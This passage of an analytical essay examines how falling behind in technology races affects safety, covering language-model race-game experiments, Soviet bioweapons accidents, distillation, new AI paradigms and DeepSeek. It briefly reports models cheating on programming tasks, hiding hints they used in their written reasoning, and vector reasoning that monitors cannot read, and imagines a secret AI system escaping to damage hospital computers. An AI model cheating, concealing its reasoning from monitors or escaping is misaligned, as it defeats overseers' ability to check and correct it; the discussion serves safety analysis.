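Real participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at this level. To get closer to that figure, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make the simulated players choose more randomly and copy success less. They treat the two copying strategies as a rough substitute for reacting to how far apart the players are. But the simulated players don't respond to that distance, so the model's resemblance to the data is not evidence that falling behind matters.

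### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves. Before each choice, a model received a description of the race so far. The researchers call the models "frontier", but several are small and cheap.

To see what drove the choices, Pham and colleagues trained a separate program for each group to predict the next move from five facts, including the gap and the rival's last move. The last column shows how much of the prediction depended on the gap:

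| Player | Unsafe choices, first five rounds | Weight of the gap in predicting the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 33% |
| People | 56% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 13% |

When a program predicted people's moves, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight, which agrees with the earlier analysis of the same data. Among the models, only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly shared this pattern. These weights show what helped predict the moves, and some of the predictions were poor. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe so rarely that the program predicting its moves did no better than chance at telling the model's Safe and Unsafe choices apart.

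Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never at 90%. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time overall, which implies that it mostly chose Safe at 60% too. A pair earns the most when both players follow this policy. But two copies that always make the same choice never get ahead of each other, so the experiment couldn't show how Opus 5 behaves when it is behind.

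The models also played much more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds of each game into 11 common patterns, and people's games included all 11. All of Opus 5's games fell into two patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but more than half of its games fit none of the patterns.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead, 30% in the middle and 33% when last, which matches the title of Fernández Domingos and Han's paper. Unsafe players tend to get ahead, which would make leaders look more careless, so the difference may be a real effect of position. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position.

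Neither language model became steadily more or less careful as the number of companies grew. In Han and colleagues' model, more companies make unsafe work more likely, but this experiment is not a clean test of that prediction because the payoffs and prompts also changed with the number of companies.

Instructions had a much larger effect than position. In some runs, Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing the company's executive as cautious or fond of risk. Among the models that played with the full range of descriptions, switching from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. With the bolder descriptions, GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe more often when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because its most reckless copies had got ahead.

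It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of questions about how a round would change the state of the race. They didn't report this test for the seven models in the table, which may well do better.

### What the games leave out

Neither experiment includes a shared disaster. A laggard has less reason to fear a private setback, so these games might exaggerate recklessness among laggards. The effect among people was still faint, but the gaps between players were small.

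The stakes were small too. Participants could earn a bonus of at most £5 from the whole session, and a setback cost them about £2. People might be more careful if a mistake could destroy their company, or they might compete harder for a prize worth billions. For the language models, the points had no value outside the game.

Players also made each choice alone and had two minutes to decide. In a company, safety staff can object to a rushed release, while investors and executives may push for it. Unlike the Soviet missile designers, players had no boss to please. They also could not talk to their rival about slowing down.

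Participants also rarely faced a hopeless gap. After five rounds, a player could be at most 2.5 steps behind. Closing a two-step gap takes four rounds in which the laggard chooses Unsafe and the leader chooses Safe, and a leader who always chooses Unsafe can't be caught. Unlike the gambles in older tournament experiments, the Unsafe option gives the laggard no chance of leaping ahead by luck. The laggard also can't quit to save money.

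An experiment could give one randomly chosen player a large head start, let the other player leave with a small payment, and make a setback cost both players their earnings. Researchers could then see whether people who are far behind quit, continue carefully or put everyone at risk. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* used unequal starting positions, but its participants chose only how much to invest.

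## Accidents in secret biological weapons programmes

In the laboratory games, each player saw what the other had just done, but rivals can't see what governments do in secret. The Soviet Union spent two decades competing with an American programme that had already closed. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, which use germs or toxins to kill or sicken people, animals or crops. At about the same time, the Soviet Union decided to enlarge its own. In April 1972 both countries signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and storing such weapons, but the Soviet Union broke it for some 20 years.

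The Soviet army began a biological weapons programme in the late 1920s. The programme later expanded to include a civilian network called Biopreparat, which officials disguised as a drug industry. By the late 1980s the whole programme employed about 60,000 people, according to *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002).

### Why the programme grew after the treaty

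The Soviet military's documents are still classified, so most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from Biopreparat scientists who defected or who talked after the Soviet Union broke up. None of them had access to decisions at the top. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) concludes from their accounts that the programme's main civilian advocate was the chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a scientific adviser to Soviet leaders.

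Soviet biology was far behind because for decades the government had banned ordinary genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin trusted. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and he argued that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make new weapons. He reportedly said that the party would pay for one weapon but not for ten medicines. The generals were receptive because they tended to copy whatever the Americans seemed to be doing.

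The purpose of the weapons is less clear. The scientists guessed that the military meant to use them against the survivors of a nuclear war with the United States, or against China, whose population was much larger.

They had all attended briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the American programme continued in secret. Some thought the briefings were crude propaganda. The Americans had tried to show that they had stopped by letting journalists watch them destroy their stocks. In August 1972 they also took the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, around former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, but he complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth but did not necessarily pass it on to the people who planned and did the work.

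American intelligence had no firm evidence in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons programme, so the Americans didn't know they were in a race. Many of the Soviet scientists believed they were still racing an American programme after it had ended.

### Smallpox on the Aral Sea

In the late summer of 1971, smallpox appeared in Aralsk, a city of about 50,000 people in Soviet Kazakhstan. The country had not recorded a case for ten years. Ten people caught the disease, and a young woman and two babies, all unvaccinated, died. The first patient was a 24-year-old fisheries researcher who had just spent several weeks on a research ship in the Aral Sea. The Soviet military tested biological weapons in the open air on Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the middle of that sea.

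Soviet health officials suggested in a secret report that she had caught smallpox while ashore at one of the ship's ports, or that someone had brought it overland from Afghanistan, where it was still common. The physician Alan Zelicoff, who analyses the outbreak in Tucker and Zilinskas's volume, telephoned her in 2002. She told him that women weren't allowed off the ship, and that she had fallen ill on 11 or 12 August, not on 6 August as the report claimed. Smallpox symptoms usually appear 11 to 15 days after infection. If her date is right, she caught it in the last days of July, when the ship was probably passing south of the island.

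Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet chief public health physician, told a Moscow newspaper in 2001 that a smallpox weapon test on Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea had infected a technician on a research ship. He said the ship had come within 15 kilometres of the island, although ships had to stay 40 kilometres away. He did not say what year this happened, as the broadcaster RFE/RL pointed out, and he wrongly claimed that everyone infected had died.

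Rigdon and Fricker, in a later study of the outbreak, call the evidence for a weapons test circumstantial. Much of it rests on one woman's memory after three decades. Her account of when she fell ill fits infection at the ports where the ship stopped on 29 and 31 July just as well as it fits a test on about 30 July, so the case for a test depends on whether she really stayed on board. Nobody has found records of smallpox in the ports, but Soviet officials often concealed epidemics. A weapons test still seems the most likely cause, mainly because a senior official who was in a position to know said so.

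If the accident happened during a test, there is no sign that haste caused it. The military had chosen an island far from the mainland, where the wind usually blew away from the staff's housing, and had closed the water around it. Whoever ordered the test either didn't know the ship was there or thought it was far enough away. Secrecy may have made the closed zone less effective, because nobody could tell a ship's crew exactly what they were avoiding. Local people knew, however, that the military tested weapons on the island.

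Doctors in Aralsk didn't suspect smallpox until 21 September, almost six weeks after the first patient fell ill. Secrecy probably doesn't explain this delay. Zelicoff compares the outbreak with one in Yugoslavia in 1972, which began when a pilgrim brought the disease home from Iraq. Doctors there took about as long to recognise smallpox, because almost none of them had ever seen it.

Once they knew of the outbreak, the authorities in Aralsk vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in less than two weeks and cut most transport to the city. They didn't tell the World Health Organization (WHO), as an international agreement required. Burgasov said that Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, ordered him not to say another word about the outbreak. Fear of exposing an illegal weapons programme can't explain the silence, because the Soviet programme was still legal in 1971. The treaty then in force banned only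 the use of biological weapons.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million people now called Yekaterinburg. Writing on technology races often mentions this accident, sometimes with the wrong details. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for example, date it to April 1982 and put the deaths at over 100. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. The Russian government's list for compensating families has 68 names, and some other estimates are higher.

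The KGB had taken the hospital records, so the investigators worked from the compensation list, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with families. They mapped where each patient had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. Of the 66 patients they could place, 60 were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran from the military compound to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown along that line for most of 2 April and hardly ever did so again that month. Five of the victims were reservists who lived elsewhere and had started classes at a neighbouring army base on the morning of 2 April.

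Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The city put up posters warning against uninspected meat, burned meat taken from vehicles at checkpoints, shot stray dogs and washed buildings and trees. Medical teams gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households, and in mid-April clinics in the worst-affected district began offering a vaccine.

Guillemin (2002), in *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis*, argues that secrecy can directly delay the diagnosis of a fatal epidemic. In Sverdlovsk, though, doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, a week after the first recorded patient fell ill. They did not know the source, which mattered because anthrax can take weeks to develop. The most common gap between exposure and illness was 9 to 10 days, and the longest among those who died was 43. At least 41 of the 66 deaths occurred on 12 April or later. If the laboratory had noticed the escape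 and reported it the same day, doctors could have offered antibiotics to everyone downwind before most of the victims felt ill.

Meselson and colleagues don't know what caused the release. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1992, wrote in a memoir that a worker had removed a clogged air filter and left a note about it. Nobody entered this in the logbook, and the next shift started the equipment without a filter. Alibek wasn't there, and he dates the mistake to the Friday before the day the weather records indicate. If he is broadly right, the cause was poor maintenance and a bad handover. Pressure to produce might make such a mistake more likely, but so might careless record-keeping at any factory.

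The Soviet account blaming meat for the outbreak lasted 13 years. Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988, and some of the scientists who later disproved it, including Meselson, found it plausible. Burgasov, the official whom Andropov had silenced over Aralsk, helped write that account. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that military work had caused the outbreak. He had been the Communist Party's chief official in the Sverdlovsk region when it happened.

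### The influenza of 1977

People often mention a third outbreak alongside these two, but its origin is less certain. In 1977 a type of influenza that had vanished in 1957 began to spread again, first in northeast China and then in the Soviet Union and around the world. It mostly infected people under about 25, who had never been exposed to it, and their illness was usually mild. Estimates of the total deaths vary widely.

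Influenza viruses change constantly as they pass between people, but this one was almost identical to samples from about 1950, so someone had probably kept it in a freezer. According to *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences*, the most likely explanations are a laboratory accident or a trial of a vaccine made from live virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats an accidental release as established, but *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* notes that nobody has confirmed the laboratory theories.

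Where the outbreak began is also uncertain. The Soviet Union reported it first, so it became known as Russian flu, but Chinese scientists had found the virus months earlier, and it may have been circulating for about a year by then.

None of these works links the virus to a weapons programme. If the vaccine theory is correct, the outbreak came from public health work by people who ignored a warning and had no known rival to catch up with. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recounts that experts at a WHO meeting in April 1976 urged extreme caution over live vaccines made from a related strain, because they had heard that researchers outside Western Europe were planning some.

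### Was the Soviet programme behind?

The Soviet Union trailed in biology but was almost certainly ahead of everyone in biological weapons after 1969. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists favoured speed over safety because they feared that the United States would catch up, which is a leader's worry. The scientists who believed the KGB may have thought they were level or behind, but they would have been mistaken, and the secrecy around them made the mistake hard to correct.

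There is a better case that the programme as a whole was a laggard's project. Zilinskas suggests that Soviet generals in the early 1970s might have thought the Americans had the stronger nuclear forces, and that the Soviet Union would come out of a nuclear war in much worse shape. Biological weapons would have offered a way to offset this disadvantage, much as missiles in Cuba had in 1962. This is a reconstruction, since no documents are available to confirm it.

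Even if this was the motive, it is hard to connect it to the accidents. The smallpox test happened before the big expansion, and after a period in the late 1960s when the programme was producing so little that the military considered closing it. The Sverdlovsk plant belonged to an institute that had been running for 30 years, and by 1979 Soviet leaders were more confident about the military balance than at the start of the decade. Nobody has shown that the staff in either place were hurrying because of the Americans. The Soviet rocket programme had bad accidents both when it was ahead and when it was behind, so the fact that accidents happened during an arms race does not by itself show that falling behind caused them.

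### Accidents in open laboratories

It is hard to tell whether secrecy caused accidents or only hid them, because the Soviet accident figures needed for a comparison are also secret. A few infections are known. In 1937 Abram Berlin, a researcher who had unknowingly caught plague while testing a vaccine, travelled to Moscow to report on his work and infected two other people. All three died. In 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, a Biopreparat scientist, died after accidentally pricking himself with a needle carrying the Marburg virus. A second scientist caught the same virus about two years later and survived.

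By contrast, the US Army's medical histories record 456 infections and three deaths between 1943 and 1969 among staff at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the American programme. The Soviet programme was far bigger but looks much safer on these numbers, probably because the Americans counted their infections and later published the total.

Outside the laboratory, the Soviet record looks worse than the American one, which has no equivalent of Sverdlovsk. But the difference might come from the plant's location in the middle of a city rather than from secrecy, since a government could also put a weapons plant there openly. Secrecy sometimes pushed dangerous work away from people. After Berlin's death the government ordered his institute to move far from Moscow, and after 1979 it moved production from Sverdlovsk to a remote site in Kazakhstan. These moves made the people of Moscow and Sverdlovsk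 safer, though nobody independent could check whether the new sites were better run.

The American programme was legal, but much of it was also secret. In 1950 the US military sprayed bacteria that it considered harmless over San Francisco to see how far they would travel. Soon afterwards a local hospital treated 11 patients for infections with the same species, and one died. Researchers still disagree about whether the spraying was responsible. The public did not learn about the test until the 1970s.

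The closest comparison from an open laboratory is a smallpox death in Birmingham, England. Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above the university's smallpox laboratory, caught the disease in August 1978 and died. The laboratory was rushing to finish its research before it was due to close at the end of that year, and an official inquiry found serious faults in its safety practices. How the virus reached her is still disputed. This open laboratory also cut corners, and it did so to meet a deadline when no rival was close behind.

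Doctors recognised smallpox about two weeks after Parker fell ill, suspicion fell on the laboratory at once, and health workers quickly traced the people she had met. Parker's mother, the only person who caught it from her, recovered. The inquiry's findings were published, and other laboratories gave up their smallpox samples until only two, in the United States and Russia, officially held any. People elsewhere could have learned the same lesson from the accident at Aralsk seven years earlier, but they didn't know that it had happened.

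In 2005 laboratories in 18 countries received samples of an influenza strain that had stopped circulating in 1968, so younger people had no immunity to it. Health authorities warned the public and told the laboratories to destroy the samples. Nobody did anything comparable when a different old strain reappeared in 1977.

Openness doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a mistake. For about ten years, an American army laboratory in Utah sent live anthrax to other laboratories, believing it was dead, until a private company discovered the mistake in 2015. No one is known to have fallen ill. *From where did the 2009 'swine-origin' influenza A virus (H1N1) emerge?* points out that viruses escape even from high-security laboratories.

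There is therefore strong evidence that secrecy delays discovery and weakens the response, but much weaker evidence that it makes the original mistake more likely. There are still good reasons to expect that it does. Inspectors can't find a missing filter in a building they don't know about, and staff who aren't allowed to discuss their work can't learn from accidents elsewhere. These effects don't depend on whether a project is ahead or behind.

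Models of technology races leave out accidents in secret programmes. In those models, secrecy means that a state doesn't know how capable its rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this secrecy can make a race safer, because two rivals who don't know they are close have less reason to drop their precautions. But a state that hides its capabilities usually also has to hide its accidents, including from its own doctors.

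### A hidden AI project

Some of this would apply to an AI project that a government or company kept secret. Its staff would have to rely on their managers for information about rivals, and managers who wanted more money or longer hours could exaggerate the threat. If an experimental system escaped and damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital might see what was failing without knowing the source, while the developer knew and kept quiet. As in Sverdlovsk, the people best able to help would have the strongest reason to say nothing. If the project kept its teams apart, its own safety researchers might never learn what had gone wrong in another team.

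A secret AI project would be easier to spot in some ways, because training a very capable model takes a lot of chips and electricity. But American intelligence missed the purpose of a programme that had whole institutes and an outdoor test site. Aerial images of a data centre don't show what is running in it or how careful its operators are.

An AI accident might be harder to trace. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, and the victims of the leak were along a line that pointed back to one building. A copied program could spread from anywhere without leaving such a line on a map, although computer logs might help if investigators could get them.

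Today's AI companies are also much less secretive than Biopreparat was. They sell their products, and customers and outside researchers test them and complain in public. Only the models they keep for internal use are similarly hidden.

After 1972, a Soviet official who reported an accident would have been admitting to a treaty violation. An AI developer can usually report an accident without confessing to a crime. A ban on advanced AI that lacked inspections could change that, because a developer that broke the ban would have the same reason to hide its accidents. But keeping the work legal doesn't ensure that accidents are reported. The Soviet programme was legal in 1971, and the government still hid the outbreak at Aralsk.

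## Unproven technical routes as a way to overtake

Cabral showed why a laggard might gamble on a different research path from the leader's even if it looks slightly worse, but the gamble only helps if another path could work. Most trailing AI developers try to copy the leader faster or get more out of their chips, and neither is likely to put them in front. A few developers, most of them newcomers, are betting on a different kind of AI.

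### Copying the leader

Copying usually means distillation, which is training one AI model on the output of a stronger one. The laggard sends the stronger model thousands of hard questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They could do this because Alibaba publishes that model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and change it.

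American companies accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models on a huge scale. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges with its models between May and July 2026. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports a similar accusation by OpenAI against the Chinese company Moonshot, which has denied building its models this way. Moonshot and DeepSeek have more recently been accused of training on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published the logs or training data that would settle the claim.

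Distillation spares laggards some of the work that takes the most computing power. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains that leading American developers have nobody more advanced to copy, so they rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and is trained to repeat what worked. They now use more than half their computing power on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Researchers estimate that Chinese AI is three to six months behind the best American models, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Others think distillation matters less, and people familiar with Chinese developers told reporters that better engineering, algorithms and data had also narrowed the gap.

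The Hindustan Times article compares a distiller to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If the leader slows down, the laggards that copy it slow down too, which gives the leader some room to be careful, but only while copying remains the laggards' main method. Anthropic says new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue. If such defences last, laggards will have more reason to develop their own methods.

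ByteDance, the Chinese internet company, is already trying to overtake the leaders. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 not to use distillation, and acknowledged that this was making the company fall behind. In his view, copying could at best keep narrowing the gap. Cabral's laggard makes a similar choice when it gives up average progress to be independent of the leader. But ByteDance can afford to do this because it earns money from other businesses. Zhang also had another reason for caution, since the US Treasury secretary has threatened Chinese companies with sanctions over distillation, according to Reuters' *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*.

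### Getting more from fewer chips

A laggard can also try to use its chips better, as DeepSeek has. Chinese developers need to, since each of the American technology giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and the laggard has 10. A method that triples what each unit can do gives the laggard the equivalent of 30 units, but it gives the leader 300 once the leader adopts it. To overtake even briefly, the laggard would need a more than tenfold improvement that the leader couldn't quickly copy. Many Chinese companies publish their methods, which makes copying easy.

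Copied and frugal models are still language models, so the leaders' safety tests work on them too, but the danger is that nobody runs those tests. Anthropic complains that Chinese companies release near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse. Distillation may make this worse, because a developer copying a model this way collects its useful answers and has little reason to collect its refusals.

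### Betting against language models

Other developers are trying to build something different. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 research-focused laboratories founded within two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

AMI Labs is one of the best-known companies pursuing an unproven technical route. Its founder, Yann LeCun, left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. Most chatbots rely on models that learn to predict the next word. AMI Labs wants to build world models, which Fortune (2025) describes as systems that understand physics, keep a lasting memory and plan complex actions. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). It has announced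 no product, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May showed current models of this type are still brittle.

World Labs, founded in 2024 by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, is further along. Its Marble model creates 3D environments that users can explore. In September 2026 the chip maker AMD agreed to buy the company for $8.2 billion in shares, according to InfoCity's *AMD приобретает разработчика искусственного интеллекта World Labs за $8,2 млрд* (2026).

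Safe Superintelligence (SSI), started in June 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is much more secretive. It has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), or $8 billion, according to Singh. In August 2026, 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) noted that SSI had still published no research, although rumours of a first model were spreading.

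None of these companies seems to have abandoned scaling because it fell behind. LeCun worked for one of the best-equipped companies in the world and thinks language models are a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Sutskever helped create OpenAI's GPT models and believes that making models bigger now brings smaller returns (余, 2026, *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*). He hasn't given up on scaling, though, and says SSI has research worth scaling. But a new company with a billion dollars couldn't have outspent OpenAI anyway, so it is hard to tell whether it chose a different route out of conviction or necessity.

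Meta is a better test of what laggards do, because it was behind and had an unproven alternative in-house in LeCun's research. After a poor reception for its Llama 4 language models in spring 2025, it responded by spending more on the leaders' method. It put $14.3 billion into the data company Scale AI and hired expensive researchers to build better language models. LeCun left a few months later.

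Some Chinese research is more closely linked to the chip shortage. In September 2025 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented SpikingBrain, a language model inspired by the way nerve cells fire only when their input passes a threshold. The team trained it on Chinese-made chips and reported that it matched ordinary open models with about 2% of the usual training data. But the team started from an Alibaba model that had already learned from far more data, so the project is partly about efficiency.

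The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is more radical. Its director, Zhu Songchun, wants systems that learn from little data, somewhat as children do. He founded it in 2020, two years before the United States imposed broad restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, so the chip shortage can't have been his original reason.

Investors have other motives. Nvidia has backed both SSI and AMI Labs, and it also sells chips to the mainstream developers. An investor with stakes in many long shots needs only one to succeed, and its survival doesn't depend on any of them.

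A bet that will probably fail at any one company may still be fairly likely to succeed at at least one of them. If, to use invented figures, each of the 29 laboratories had an independent 2% chance of a breakthrough big enough to overtake the leaders, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 44%. With a 0.5% chance each, it would be about 14%. The real chances probably aren't independent, since many of the laboratories share ideas.

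### How often newcomers win elsewhere

Other industries are only a rough guide to the odds of overtaking this way. In 2000 the marketing scholars Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis published a study of radical innovations in consumer and office products. Firms that hadn't sold the previous kind of product introduced slightly more than half of these innovations, but after the Second World War established firms introduced most of them. The study recorded which firm introduced each innovation, but not whether that firm overtook its rivals, and some of the established firms were laggards.

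In Clayton Christensen's better-known theory of disruptive innovation, newcomers with simpler, cheaper products displace established firms. In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of the examples Christensen and a co-author had used. Only seven fitted every part of the theory. Neither study measures how often trailing firms overtake through a new technology, because that would require counting those that tried one and failed.

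### What today's safety methods assume

A successful new route would be a safety problem partly because developers designed most of today's safety methods for language models. Standard tests judge a model's written answers to questions. Much alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as people intend, rewards answers that human raters prefer. Monitoring software scans conversations for signs of misuse.

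A system that predicts how objects move or how air flows produces no written answers for people to judge. NDTV's *AI Founders Turned Down Bezos' Billions To Build Physics-First Model* describes Accelerated Understanding, a company whose model does not use the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. The company says that in tests the model handled 5 trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, about 5 million times what leading language models can usually take. No human reviewer could check an input of that size, even if it were text.

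LeCun argues that his approach could be safer. A planner with a world model considers possible actions, predicts the result of each and picks the one that best meets its objective, so designers can write limits into the objective. A household robot could reject any plan that would bring its arm too close to a person. But the limit applies only to what the model predicts. If a brittle model predicts that the person will stay still but the person reaches out, the robot can hit them while following its rule. Testers would have to check the predictions, which is different from checking answers.

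### Reasoning that nobody can read

A smaller change could also weaken monitoring. Many of today's language models write out their reasoning before they answer. At each step, the model turns the text so far into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and uses it to choose the next word or piece of a word, which it adds to the text. A long chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through words, which people or another model can read.

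Words carry far less information than vectors can. Choosing one of 100,000 word pieces conveys at most about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, though the model would use only part of that. If a model could pass the vector to its next step, it might reason in fewer steps and keep several possibilities open at once.

Researchers at Meta and the University of California San Diego tried a method called Coconut in December 2024. They first trained a small language model to reason in text, then gradually replaced the written steps with vectors that went straight back into the model. On a set of logic puzzles, the model got 97% right, compared with 77.5% when reasoning in text, and took less than a third as many steps. On school maths problems, it got 34% right, compared with 43% when reasoning in text. The model was tiny by current standards, so it isn't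 clear whether the method would help a frontier system.

Developers could miss more misbehavior if they could no longer read a model's reasoning as text. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of its cheating on programming tasks, while one that saw only its actions and outputs caught 60%.

Written reasoning is an incomplete record, however. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic planted hints in questions and found that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one. And vectors can be read to some extent. The Coconut paper translated some of its vectors back into likely words and found intermediate results of calculations. That may have worked because the model had first learned to reason in text, and it could stop working after long training without text.

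Leaders, like laggards seeking speed, might give up readable reasoning, in their case to protect their lead from distillation. Distillers want a model's written reasoning because it shows how to solve a problem, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI moved to close a loophole that exposed it. A model that reasoned in vectors would produce no written reasoning to copy.

### Bets made for safety

Some people are leaving the main route because they think it is dangerous. SSI says its only goal and only product is a safe superintelligence. Singh describes Cognitive Emulation, a design by the start-up Conjecture that is meant to limit what a system can do and make it reason in ways people can understand. If such a design worked, the new paradigm would improve safety. But SSI is so secretive that outsiders can't judge whether its methods are any safer.

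Most of these bets will probably fail without hurting anyone except the investors. If one succeeds, the danger depends on how much time passes between the breakthrough and wide use. That time could be short. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI expects to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. Safety researchers might need longer than that to build tests for an unfamiliar system.

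Leaders also change their methods. Google researchers invented the Transformer, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, when it was at or near the front. The shift towards reinforcement learning since then has changed AI development more than any of the newcomers' unproven methods. A leader can try a new design while continuing to develop the old one, but a laggard with few chips can rarely do both. The leader may also have more safety researchers to adapt the tests, but if they miss something, the new system will reach many more users than a laggard's would.

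## DeepSeek's safety record under a shortage of chips

DeepSeek has the best-documented shortage of chips among trailing developers, which makes it a good case for studying whether such shortages lead developers to neglect safety. The Chinese company, an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer, became famous in January 2025 when it released R1, a reasoning model that did almost as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. It publishes its models' weights.

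### Short of chips

High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the American export restrictions began in October 2022. DeepSeek trained V3, the model R1 is built on, on 2,048 H800s, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China and that the US government banned in October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the chip bans. In December 2025 DeepSeek blamed gaps in V3.2's general knowledge on having trained it with less computing power than leading competitors used. American officials have accused the company of getting banned chips through intermediaries, so its supply is uncertain.

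Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek's V3.2 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 16 times as many, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. V3.2 scores 146 on Epoch's index of general capability, and GPT-5, released four months earlier, scores 150. DeepSeek is therefore much further behind in computing power than in what its models can do.

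The shortage also seems to affect customers. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* describes a five-hour outage in October 2026, which some experts blamed on too little computing power, and notes that slowdowns have become more common. In September, DeepSeek began sending requests for its largest model, V4 Pro, to the new V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters (Franzen 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*), compared with V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion, so it is probably cheaper to run. DeepSeek may also have rerouted the requests because it thought the newer model was better.

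### How many months behind

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and followed it with new versions in August, September and October. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimates from reasoning tests that V4 Pro is about three to six months behind the best models.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, put the gap at about eight months. It chose nine benchmarks in five fields before seeing any results, and two of them use questions that aren't public. V4 Pro scored 96–97% on three public maths contests, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high as V4 Pro's.

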